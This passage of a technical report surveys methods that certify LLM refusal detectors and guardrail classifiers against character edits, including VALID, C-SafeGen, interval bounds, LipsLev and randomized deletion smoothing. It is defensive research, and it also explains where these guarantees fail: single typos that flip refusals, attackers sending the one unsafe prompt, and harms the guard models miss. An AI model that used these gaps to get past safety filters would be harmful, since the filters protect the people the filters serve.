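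An attacker can choose the prompt, but *G*(*y*) doesn't depend on it. VALID rejects *y* whenever the prompt makes the main model produce *y* with probability above 2ᵏᴺ*G*(*y*). One attempt therefore delivers *y* with probability at most 2ᵏᴺ*G*(*y*), and *T* attempts deliver it with probability at most *T* times that.

For a 20-token reply, with *k* at 5 and one attempt, the bound is 2⁻⁶⁰, which is less than 10⁻¹⁸, if the reply is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/256. If the reply is medical and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/8, the bound is 2⁴⁰. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't restrict the medical reply.

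Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With *k* set to reject 10% of on-topic replies, 95% of the off-topic test replies had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical system, rejecting 15% of on-topic replies kept the limit below 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic reply in the test set. The score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with the limit at 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

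Each of these limits applies to one exact text. Suppose there are 10¹² ways to word an off-topic answer, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The limits add up to 100, so they don't bound the probability that the system gives one of these answers. Emde and colleagues would prefer a bound on the total but cannot compute one because there are too many possible texts to list.

An answer can also be on topic but unsafe. Dangerous advice about medicines is medical text, and the guide may be too small to distinguish it from good advice. The guide also doesn't take the question into account. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns, but a tax chatbot could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.

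VALID's limits hold for every prompt, so they cover far more than a set of small edits to one request. But they don't guarantee that a refused request stays refused. One typo may still turn a refusal into a harmful reply on the permitted subject, or into one of many off-topic replies, each improbable on its own.

### Average risk over many prompts

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a reply while the model is writing it. The system splits the reply into claims, usually at a full stop or a line break. After each claim, a guard model estimates the risk of the text so far. If the risk is too high, the system deletes the claim and the model tries again from the end of the previous one. If the model gets stuck, the system disturbs the model's stored internal state to get a different continuation. This can catch a reply that begins with a refusal and complies later, as long as the guard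 model detects the harm.

The guarantee comes from conformal methods, which use results on a sample of prompts to bound the risk on new prompts from the same source. Kang and colleagues define the risk of a reply as 1 minus the guard model's probability that the reply is safe. They average this risk over the sample and add a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. For example, with 500 prompts, an average risk of 5% and 95% confidence, their formula gives an upper bound between 7% and 8%.

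The tests used two collections of harmful requests with attack suffixes added. The target for average risk was 10%, and the measured risk stayed below it in every configuration tested. The system needed about 7 seconds per prompt, or under 5 when it stored earlier computations. Generating ten complete replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

The proof of the main theorem bounds the average risk across prompts, although the theorem is worded as a claim about each prompt. An average risk of 10% could mean no risk on nine prompts and certain harm on the tenth. An attacker would look for the tenth prompt and send it every time. The prompts would then no longer come from the same source as the sample, and Kang and colleagues warn that such a shift can undermine the guarantee. They optimized their attack suffixes against the underlying models and not against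 the guarded system, so the suffixes don't show whether the guarantee would hold against such an attacker.

The bound also depends on the guard model used to measure risk. If the guard model fails to detect a kind of harm, the measured risk can be low even when the replies are dangerous.

An average of this kind does not give a radius in characters. The system may handle a sampled request safely, while a version with one typo leads to harm. If such versions are rare among the prompts the sample was drawn from, they hardly affect the average.

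### Regions inside a guardrail classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, also study detectors, but examine their internal representations instead of their input. They trained three *guardrail classifiers* (refusal detectors, in this report's terms) from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. It then multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the classifier flags the prompt.

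Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and enclosed the hidden states in a *hyper-rectangle*, a box with one dimension for each number in a hidden state. They rotated the box to fit the data tightly. The lowest score in the box is at the corner at the lower edge of every dimension with a positive weight and the upper edge of every dimension with a negative weight. If that score exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. This proof is exact and takes very little computation.

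The proof failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues tried one box and several smaller ones, each with two thresholds, and some point always scored below the threshold. They call these points safety holes but cannot convert them back into text, so a hole may not correspond to any prompt that someone could type.

Some of these failures are to be expected for a simpler reason, which is that several of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains such a text must fail, whatever else it contains. The result confirms that the classifiers miss some known toxic texts, but it is weak evidence that they miss others. Even a successful proof would have covered only part of the problem, since the single box for the Llama classifier contained just 23% of new toxic texts.

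Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same hidden states and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless texts, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but also raised its false refusals from 6 to 59 of 100 harmless test texts. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, so their reliability depends on how well the distributions fit the hidden states. For Llama, Kezins and colleagues had to use a simplified distribution that ignores how the numbers in the hidden state vary together.

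The method gives no radius in characters because it examines only the classifier's final step. One typo can change several tokens, and the layers before that step may turn this into a small or a large change in the hidden state. A proof about character edits would need to limit that change by following the effect of an edit through every layer.

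## Certify a small classifier exactly

Researchers developed most deterministic certification methods on small classifiers that label news items by topic or film reviews as positive or negative. The same methods apply to a refusal detector, because it also assigns one of a few fixed labels.

### Check every string

The simplest method is to run the classifier on every string in the edit set. If all the decisions agree, the certificate is complete. Otherwise, any string that changes the decision is a working attack.

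If requests use only the 95 printable ASCII characters, a 60-character request has 60 × 94 = 5,640 variants with one substitution, 5,735 distinct variants with one insertion and at most 60 with one deletion. Including the original, that makes at most 11,436 strings. Two substitutions give another 15.6 million, because there are 1,770 pairs of positions and 94² ways to change each pair. With insertions and deletions included, about 65 million strings are within two edits.

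A detector that takes 20 milliseconds per string would need less than four minutes to check every one-edit variant of a request, but about 15 days to check every variant within two edits. At one edit, an auditor could certify a list of 100 requests in under seven hours. Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed this kind of check on very small networks. News items, which required checking up to 85,686 strings each, took 15 to 29 seconds on average, and full-length articles took 16 to 20 minutes. At two edits, the check exceeded the time limit on all four datasets.

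Exhaustive checking also works on a generative model with deterministic decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Each string then has one reply, which a judge can label. At five seconds per reply, 11,436 replies take about 16 hours, so this is feasible for a few important requests. The result does not apply to a service that picks tokens at random. Small rounding differences between machines can also change which token is most probable, so the check has to use the same set-up as the deployed system.

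With Unicode's 150,000 characters, the one-edit set grows from 11,436 strings to about 18 million, and there are about 40 trillion strings with two substitutions. A filter can undo this growth by replacing each character with a single printable ASCII character or deleting it. One edit before such a filter causes at most one edit after it, so checking the 11,436 ASCII strings covers every one-edit Unicode string. The filter must never turn one character into several, as some standard normalization rules do. If a rule splits the joined character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i", inserting that one character causes two edits after the filter.

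Restricting the permitted edits also shrinks the set of variants. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allowed only replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. A sentence from a film review then had at most 206 variants with one typo, 21,116 with up to two and about 1.4 million with up to three. This restriction models accidental typos well, but an attacker could substitute any character.

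### Map misspellings to one form

Checking becomes much easier when many strings reach the classifier as the same input. A detector that first converts all text to lower case makes the same decision however many letters an attacker capitalizes, and this guarantee needs no computation. The guarantee would cover the random switches of case that *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* used in its test, but the detector can no longer distinguish "US" from "us".

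Jones, Jia and colleagues extended this idea to typos in *Robust Encodings* (2020). They took 100,000 common English words and grouped those that a typo could make indistinguishable. Their system replaces every word with the most common member of its group. It assigns a misspelling to the group of the most common word it could have come from, so "aet" counts as "at" rather than "abet". Any string that isn't a listed word or a typo of one becomes a blank. The classifier, a version of the language model BERT, receives only these replacements.

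Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word: an inserted, deleted or substituted letter, or a swap of two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters of each word had to stay the same. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under these rules, and the film reviews in one of their datasets average 10⁹⁷ variants each. But for 66% of those reviews, all the variants led to the same replacement words, so running the classifier once was enough to certify them. For the others, Jones and colleagues ran it on every possible combination of replacement words, usually fewer than nine.

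Averaged over six language tasks, the classifier was correct on every permitted variant of 71.3% of test inputs. This figure is exact, apart from a few inputs with more than 10,000 combinations, which Jones and colleagues counted as failures. Ordinary accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for BERT without the replacement step. A refusal system could limit the effect of this loss by giving the replacement words only to the detector and the original text to the main model. The lower accuracy would then cause missed requests and false refusals, but it would not make the main model's answers worse.

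The guarantee covers a typo in every word of a long request but not a single changed first letter or added space, so its certified radius in Levenshtein distance is zero. Allowing more edits would put more words in the same group. If first letters could change, "bomb", "comb" and "tomb" would be grouped together. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered a similar grouping for words of similar meaning and found that chains of near-synonyms would put 19,122 of 50,000 words in a single group, including "good" and "bad".

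Better grouping can't remove this conflict entirely. "How to make a bomb" and "how to make a comb" are one edit apart, so any detector whose refusal of the first question is certified at radius 1 must also refuse the second.

### Carry a range of values through the network

*Interval bound propagation* checks a whole set of inputs in one calculation instead of checking each input separately. It gives every input number a lower and an upper limit, then works out limits for each layer from those of the layer before. If the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score, no input in the set can change the decision.

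Most of a simple network consists of two operations. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights *W* and adds constants *b*. Write *W*⁺ for the positive weights and *W*⁻ for the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. If the inputs lie between *l* and *u*, the outputs lie between

*W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *b* and *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*.

The lower limit combines positive weights with the smallest inputs and negative weights with the largest. The other operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it changes the limits *l* and *u* to max(0, *l*) and max(0, *u*).

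Consider a detector with two inputs, *x*₁ between 1 and 2 and *x*₂ between 0 and 2. It has two neurons,

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂),

and it flags a request when the score *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.5 is positive. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The sum lies between 1 and 4, and so does *h*₂. The score is therefore between 0.5 and 5.5, and the detector flags every input in the range.

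These limits are valid but loose. The lowest value of *h*₁ requires a large *x*₂, while the lowest value of *h*₂ requires *x*₂ to be 0. Both can't happen at once, and the true minimum score is 1.5. If the detector subtracted 1.2 instead of 0.5, the calculated minimum would be −0.2 and the proof would fail, even though the true minimum would be 0.8. Each additional layer can add to this error.

Jia and colleagues applied the method to word substitutions. They listed up to eight similar words for each word in a film review and computed the smallest box containing their embeddings. The network could then process one box per word instead of a median of 10³¹ variants of each review. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds.

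Such a proof usually works only if the network was trained for it. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of reviews on an ordinarily trained convolutional network, which slides a small window along the text. They then trained a network to reduce a mixture of its normal error and the worst error the interval limits allowed. This raised certified accuracy to 74.2%, and an attack left 75.0% of reviews correctly classified, so the limits were nearly tight. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long.

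### Why a box fails for free character edits

A box limits each position separately, which suits an attacker who may change every word to one of a few alternatives, but not one who may change a single character anywhere to anything. Suppose the text is "cat" and one substitution is allowed. Any of the three letters might change, so the limits for each position have to include every printable character. The box then contains all 857,375 strings of three printable characters, including "dog", which one substitution can't produce. For a 60-character request, the proof could succeed only if the detector flagged every string of 60 printable characters, including harmless ones.

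Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found a tighter shape than the box. They represent the text as one long vector **x** and every permitted single substitution as a displacement **d** from it. A text with two substitutions is **x** + **d**₁ + **d**₂, which is the midpoint between **x** + 2**d**₁ and **x** + 2**d**₂. To cover up to *k* substitutions, they can therefore stretch each single displacement *k* times and take the shape spanned by **x** and the resulting points. Unlike the box, this shape does not include every way of changing all the positions at once.

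The method passes each of these points through the first layer, records the lowest and highest values, and uses ordinary intervals from there on. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tested it on film reviews with up to three keyboard typos. Their network classified every variant correctly for 73.1% of test sentences, while an ordinarily trained network did so for 10.3%. They found both figures by checking every variant, and the interval method certified a similar share of the first network's sentences with a small fraction of the computation. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 79.8% to 74.2%. On news items with up to two typos, it fell by only about two points.

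These results depend on the small keyboard edit set. With free substitution, a 60-character request has 5,641 points to pass through the first layer, and a long article has tens of thousands. Insertions and deletions are a more basic problem because the method requires inputs of a fixed length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues handled them by running every one-edit variant through the network up to the step that combines all positions into one vector, and drawing the box there. This takes as long as exhaustive checking and certifies fewer texts. It also covers only one edit, because stretching the displacements no longer accounts for multiple edits.

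### Edits described by rules

Some attacks are easier to describe as rules than as a distance. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines a small language for such rules. Each rule has a pattern to look for, a set of replacements and a maximum number of uses. A rule that deletes up to two common function words can turn "They are at school" into "They at school", "They are school" or "They school". Other rules can swap neighbouring letters or replace words with synonyms. Someone certifying a refusal detector could write rules for known tricks, such as putting full stops between letters.

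Zhang and colleagues use the rules mainly for training. Their interval calculation handles only rules that keep the text the same length, and for the rest they search for damaging examples. Because this search can't prove that no damaging example exists, they evaluate the trained models by checking every permitted string.

Later work turned rules of this kind into certificates. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes ARC, which certifies recurrent networks. These models read a text one element at a time and update an internal state. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ARC can handle only a small number of changes. It can cover some edits that change the text's length, such as removing a function word or repeating a word, but its rules give a Levenshtein radius only if they include every possible character edit.

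### Small transformers

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, and so are many detectors. A transformer uses *self-attention*, which lets the representation of each token draw on every other token. It calculates the weight for each pair of tokens by multiplying numbers computed from the two and passing the results through *softmax*, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verification method for Transformers. Self-attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, whereas a layer in most simpler networks multiplies uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In self-attention, a change to one token also affects the calculation at every position.

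The method replaces fixed limits with linear formulas in the inputs, which lets some errors cancel. In the two-neuron example, ReLU never makes a number smaller, so *h*₁ is at least *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *h*₂ is at least *x*₁ + *x*₂. Adding these bounds cancels *x*₂, so the score is at least 2*x*₁ − 0.5, which is 1.5 at its lowest. This is the true minimum, whereas intervals gave 0.5.

Products are harder to bound with a linear formula. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved this step in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. If *q* and *k* both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most *q* and at most *k*. The 2020 method always uses the same one of these limits, even where the other is lower. Always using the lower limit would be more accurate, but it would no longer be a single linear formula, and the number of cases would grow exponentially from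 layer to layer. Liu and colleagues write the lower limit as *q* − ReLU(*q* − *k*), which lets them use established techniques for finding a good linear bound on a ReLU.

They compared their method with the 2020 one on 1,400 verification tasks, using ten sentiment classifiers that included versions of TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Their method gave tighter results on most tasks but took longer. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) improves the bounds on softmax, another part of self-attention, and applies them to a transformer trained on film reviews.

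Liu and colleagues certify that a decision stays the same when the embeddings of chosen words move by up to a set distance. This can cover synonyms whose embeddings are close enough, but not a typo that splits a token. Even for the changes they do cover, they describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

### Divide the margin by the effect of one edit

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, covers insertions, deletions and substitutions without listing any altered strings. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, which here is one character edit.

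Let *g* be the *margin*, the score of the chosen label minus the score of another label. If one edit can change the margin by at most *G*, then *k* edits can change it by at most *kG*. The decision cannot switch to the other label while *kG* is smaller than *g*, so the certified radius is *g*/*G*, rounded down. With more than two labels, each alternative label gives its own radius, and the certified radius is the smallest of them.

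The remaining task is to find *G*. LipsLev uses a convolutional network that reads single characters, and it calculates *G* by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a difference. Levenshtein distance applies only to strings, but inside the network a text is a sequence of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use the *ERP distance*, which extends edit distance to sequences of vectors. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length.

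- The embedding layer turns each character into a vector. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one vector, so it causes an ERP distance of at most *M*(*E*), which is either the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
- A convolutional layer looks at *q* neighbouring vectors at a time and multiplies each by its own weight matrix. As the window moves along, every vector passes through each of the *q* matrices once. The layer can therefore enlarge the distance by at most *M*(*K*), the sum of the matrices' norms, where a norm is the most that a matrix can lengthen a vector.
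- ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its factor is 1.
- The network then adds up the vectors at all positions. The total can change by no more than the ERP distance, because each replacement, insertion or deletion changes the total by at most its own cost.
- The last layer computes the scores. The margin between labels *y* and *z* depends on the difference between their weight vectors, which adds a factor of ‖*w*_y − *w*_z‖.

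For a network with *n* convolutional layers, this gives

*G* = ‖*w*_y − *w*_z‖ × *M*(*K*₁) × … × *M*(*K*ₙ) × *M*(*E*).

Suppose the embedding factor is 0.5, a single convolutional layer has a factor of 2 and the last layer has a factor of 1.5. Then *G* is 1.5. A request with a margin of 3.5 has a certified radius of 2, because two edits can lower the margin by at most 3 and a third might reverse the decision. The network has to process the request only once, however large the radius or the alphabet.

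As with intervals, networks trained in the ordinary way can't be certified in practice. On film reviews, they had 86% to 89% accuracy, but their *G* ranged from 129 to 2,850 and none of their decisions had a certificate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues solved this by dividing each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps *G* at or below 1 but weakens the classifier considerably. The following results are for networks that measure vectors by their ordinary (Euclidean) length. The figures for fake news come from only 50 articles.

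| Task | Accuracy without edits | Correct on every one-edit variant (exhaustive) | Certified at one edit (intervals) | Certified at one edit (LipsLev) | Certified at two edits (LipsLev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.95% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 60.60% | 46.73% | 37.57% | 8.67% | 0.87% |
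| Fake news | 98.00% | 88.67% | 87.33% | 87.33% | 71.33% |

On AG-News, LipsLev did not certify more than a third of the decisions that exhaustive checking proved correct and robust at one edit. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per item, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive checking. But the network misclassified a quarter of the items even without edits, whereas the ordinarily trained network of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues misclassified about a tenth of the same dataset's test items. Other ways of measuring vectors gave better results on some tasks. On full film reviews, for example, the best certified accuracy at one edit was 31.37% with LipsLev and 61.50% with intervals.

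Longer texts were easier to certify. The certified AG-News items averaged 259 characters and the uncertified ones 228. In a larger test on 1,000 fake-news articles, LipsLev certified about 76% at two edits and about 4% at ten. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one edit usually changes the meaning of a longer text less. Harmful requests are often a single sentence, so results for a refusal detector built this way would probably be closer to those for the film review sentences than to those for the articles. Under 1% of the film review sentences were certified at two edits, and 30% were misclassified even when unaltered, which is far too weak to rely on.

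### Obstacles in a large language model

Tokenizers make it hard to bound how much a character edit changes the network's input. LipsLev requires a limit on how far one edit can move the sequence of embeddings, but the bound for GPT-2's merge rules, quoted earlier, allows one edit to change millions of tokens. Interval methods require the number of tokens to stay the same. A detector could take single characters as input instead, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that transformers that do this perform poorly on some classification tasks.

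Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text, so its sensitivity grows as its input values get larger. Researchers working on images have built modified transformers with a finite constant, and have calculated constants that hold only near a given input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think either approach would be hard to extend to Levenshtein distance.

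Depth makes loose bounds much worse. If every layer widened the calculated range 1.5 times more than necessary, the range after 32 layers would be over 400,000 times too wide. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the bounds available then proved nothing useful for BERT, which is tiny by current standards. LipsLev prevents this growth by dividing by each layer's factor, but both ordinary and certified accuracy fell when Abad Rocamora and colleagues increased the number of convolutional layers from one to four. They suspect that the training signal fades as it passes through the constrained layers.

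Recent surveys report little progress on character edits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents LipsLev when discussing certified language models, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of Lipschitz methods, calls LipsLev "a first step" into language. Liu and colleagues have made progress, but on embedding distances in small models.

Two of the exact methods avoid these obstacles because they don't require analyzing the network's internals. Robust encodings work with a model of any size, but only for the typos they were designed for. Exhaustive checking gives a true Levenshtein certificate for a large detector, including its tokenizer, but for short requests it is computationally feasible only at a radius of one edit.

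## Certify a larger classifier by voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing runs the base model on randomly altered copies of a request and takes a vote of its answers. A short calculation then bounds how far a few edits to the request can shift the vote, so the method can certify a large classifier against more than one edit without checking every possible edited request.

### From a vote to a radius

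For a detector that alters requests by deleting characters, the procedure that Huang and colleagues give in *RS-Del* has five steps:

1. Delete each character of the request with probability *ψ*, the noise rate. Repeat this to get, say, 1,000 shortened copies.
2. Run the base model on every copy. The majority answer, "harmful" or "harmless", becomes the decision.
3. Draw a fresh batch of copies, usually a larger one, and count how many receive the same answer.
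4. From this count, compute a lower bound on *μ*, the probability that a random copy receives this answer.
5. Convert the bound into a certified radius. If the bound is below one half, abstain.

Step 3 uses a fresh batch because the winning answer's lead in the first batch may be partly due to chance. Reusing the first batch would bias the bound in that answer's favor.

Step 4 uses a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a count. Suppose *k* of *n* copies receive the winning answer. The lower bound is the value of *p* that solves

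Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = *α*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* copies out of *n*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or more such answers if the true share were *p*. A true share below this bound would produce so high a count with probability less than *α*, so the bound is too high in at most a fraction *α* of all runs. This holds for any number of copies, whereas the usual normal approximation can be too optimistic when nearly all copies agree.

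With *α* at 0.05, 990 votes out of 1,000 prove a share of at least about 98.3%, and 9,900 out of 10,000 prove at least about 98.8%. A unanimous sample can't prove a share of 100%. If all *n* copies agree, the bound is *α*^(1/*n*), which is 99.93% for 4,000 copies.

### Why the model's insides don't matter

The conversion in step 5 uses only the share *μ* and the noise rate *ψ*, so it holds for every base model with that share, even one built to fail on exactly the strings an attacker would choose. The proof doesn't require the model's weights or limits on individual layers. It also doesn't require analyzing the tokenizer, because the deletions happen before the text reaches it. Huang and colleagues note that query access, for example through a paid interface, is enough. This avoids all the obstacles that stop exact methods from working on large models.

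The proof must cover the worst model that fits the observed share, which makes it pessimistic. For random noise on images, this worst case can be solved exactly, as Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* If the possible noisy copies are ranked by how much more likely they are to come from the altered input than from the original, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that the worst model gives its wrong answers to the copies at the top. Huang and colleagues found this calculation intractable for edit distance and used a looser bound. The true radius of a smoothed text classifier may therefore be larger than the certified one.

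Most classifiers are inaccurate on text with parts deleted unless they were trained on such text. *RS-Del* and its successors therefore train the base model on altered copies, which requires access to the weights. An operator who can only query a model still gets valid certificates, but probably for fewer requests and at smaller radii.

### From synonyms to deletions

Researchers first applied smoothing to text using alterations that keep the number of words fixed. SAFER, which Ye and colleagues published in 2020, randomly replaces words with synonyms and certifies against synonym substitutions. RanMASK, from 2023, replaces a fixed share of the words with a mask symbol. It certifies against substitutions by any word, but the guarantee no longer holds if even one word is inserted.

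Text-CRS, from 2024, tries to cover insertions and deletions as well. It treats a text as a sequence of word embeddings, with padding at the end, and certifies against two kinds of change: moving words to other positions and altering their embeddings. An appendix to *CERT-ED* calculates that the resulting edit-distance radius for deletions is zero for any text of more than two words. For a text of *n* words, Text-CRS can certify a total movement of at most *n* places. Deleting the first word of a ten-word text moves the other nine words one place each and sends the empty slot nine places to the end, a total of 18, which exceeds the limit of 10. For insertions, the certified radius is zero for every text at the settings reported in Text-CRS.

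Random deletion solves this problem because it can reduce two texts of different lengths to the same copy. Of the methods in the table, only the last three give a useful Levenshtein radius.

| Method | Random alteration | Unit counted | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Swaps words for synonyms | Words | Synonym substitutions |
| RanMASK | Masks words | Words | Substitutions |
| Text-CRS | Reorders words and changes their embeddings | Words | Reordering and embedding changes |
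| RS-Del | Deletes bytes | Bytes | Insertions, deletions and substitutions |
| CERT-ED | Deletes words | Words | Insertions, deletions and substitutions |
| AdaptDel | Deletes words, at a higher rate in longer texts | Words | Insertions, deletions and substitutions |

In the *CERT-ED* experiments, a "token" is a piece of text between spaces, not a language model's subword. The same proof works for single characters if the system deletes characters instead of words.

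### How far edits can shift the vote

The proof compares the copies of two texts through their *longest common subsequence*, the longest string that deletions alone can produce from both. For "lock" and "luck", this is "lck". At a noise rate of 0.8, a copy of "lock" loses its "o" with probability 0.8, leaving a random shortening of "lck". A copy of "luck" loses its "u" with the same probability, also leaving a random shortening of "lck". So 80% of the copies follow the same distribution for both words.

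Suppose the classifier judges 99% of the copies of "lock" harmful. In the worst case, the other 1% are all among the 80% shared with "luck", which leaves 79% that are both shared and judged harmful. These harmful copies also make up 79% of the copies of "luck". The proof assumes that the classifier judges every copy of "luck" that keeps its "u" harmless, so the guaranteed share of harmful copies of "luck" is 79%.

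The general case works in the same way. Let *a* be the number of characters of the original that lie outside the common subsequence, and *b* the number of characters of the altered text that lie outside it. A copy of the original is shared with probability *ψ*ᵃ, and at most 1 − *μ* of all copies receive a different answer. Among the shared copies, the winning answer therefore has a share of at least 1 − (1 − *μ*)/*ψ*ᵃ. A copy of the altered text is shared with probability *ψ*ᵇ, so its share of the winning answer is at least

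*ψ*ᵇ(1 − (1 − *μ*)/*ψ*ᵃ).

Any common subsequence would give a valid bound, but the longest one makes *a* and *b* as small as possible. Each kind of edit then has its own formula:

- After *r* substitutions, *a* and *b* are both *r*, and the share is at least *μ* − 1 + *ψ*ʳ.
- After *r* insertions, *a* is 0 and *b* is *r*, and the share is at least *μψ*ʳ.
- After *r* deletions, *a* is *r* and *b* is 0, and the share is at least 1 − (1 − *μ*)/*ψ*ʳ.

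These formulas count the attacker's edits to the certified text. *CERT-ED* counts edits from the altered text back to the certified one, so its deletion formula is the insertion formula given here.

Substitutions shift the guaranteed share the most, and no mixture of *r* edits does worse than *r* substitutions. The Levenshtein radius is therefore the largest *r* for which *μ* − 1 + *ψ*ʳ is still at least one half, or

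*r* = log(1.5 − *μ*)/log *ψ*, rounded down.

With more than two labels, *CERT-ED* also uses an upper bound *μ*′ on the runner-up's share of the votes, replacing 1.5 − *μ* with (2 + *μ*′ − *μ*)/2. Suppose the leading topic of a news item has 70% of the votes, the runner-up has 10% and the rest are spread over other topics. At a noise rate of 0.9, the radius is then 3 instead of 2. A refusal detector has only two labels, so this refinement doesn't increase its radius.

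### A radius for a 60-character request

Suppose that *μ* is 0.99 and the detector decides by majority. The certified radius depends heavily on the noise rate:

| Noise rate | Characters left of 60, on average | Radius for any edits | Radius for insertions only | Radius for deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 37 |

At a noise rate of 0.5, one substitution lowers the guaranteed share to 49% and one insertion lowers it to 49.5%, both below half, so the certificate covers deletions only. At 0.9, the guaranteed share after six substitutions is still 52.1%, because a random copy is more likely to have lost every character the attacker changed.

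But the table assumes a share of 0.99. At a noise rate of 0.9, one possible copy of "Explain how someone could open a lock without having its key." is "lweckh". No classifier can tell from six scattered letters whether a request is harmful, so for requests of this length the share would fall far below 0.99 and the radius would shrink or vanish. A 231-word film review keeps about 23 words at the same noise rate, and those often still show whether the reviewer liked the film.

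Deleting whole words doesn't solve the problem for the short request. The question about the lock has 11 words, and at a noise rate of 0.9 a copy has a 31% chance of losing all of them. An empty copy gets the same answer whatever the request was. If that answer is "harmless", the share of copies labeled "harmful" can't exceed 69% even with a perfect base model, and the certified radius is at most one word. Adding or removing a single space counts as two word edits, so a one-word radius doesn't cover it.

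The sample size also limits the radius. At a noise rate of 0.8, a radius of 3 requires a proven share of at least 98.8%. If 99% of the sampled copies agree, a sample of 1,000 gives a proven share of only 98.3% and a radius of 2, while a sample of 10,000 gives a proven share just high enough for a radius of 3.

The certificate applies to the true majority over all possible copies of an altered request, but the running system votes over only a sample of them. In the example with six substitutions, the true share may be as low as 52.1%. At that share, a vote over 1,000 copies would go the wrong way about 9% of the time, while a vote over 10,000 would almost never do so. A cautious operator could also refuse whenever the vote is too close to call.

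Operators can increase the radius for one label by requiring less than a majority of votes for it. If the detector refuses whenever the share of "harmful" votes reaches a threshold *ν*, the radius of a refusal is log(1 + *ν* − *μ*)/log *ψ*, rounded down. With *μ* at 0.99 and a noise rate *ψ* of 0.9, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 6 to 20. Huang and colleagues did this for malware, because an attacker has little reason to make a harmless file look malicious. At a noise rate of 0.995, the median radius for malicious files rose to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. For a refusal detector, a low threshold may cause more false refusals.

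### How much deletion a classifier can stand

Under majority vote, the noise rate *ψ* limits the radius. Even if every copy agrees, *ψ*ʳ must be at least one half, so the radius can't exceed log 2/log(1/*ψ*). The largest possible whole-number radius is 6 at a noise rate of 0.9, 68 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995.

The malware detector in *RS-Del* nearly reaches this ceiling. Its median radii on one dataset were 6, 68 and 137 bytes at these three noise rates, so the votes on a typical file were almost unanimous. Accuracy was 98.9% without smoothing and still 96.5% at a noise rate of 0.995. At 0.999, the median radius rose to 688 bytes but accuracy fell to 83.7%. Accuracy fell more sharply on a second dataset, from 98.9% to 86.9% at a noise rate of 0.99. These files are long enough to classify even after most of their bytes are deleted. On the first dataset, a median radius of 137 bytes was only about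 0.06% of the file, so a typical file had roughly 250,000 bytes, of which over 1,000 remained.

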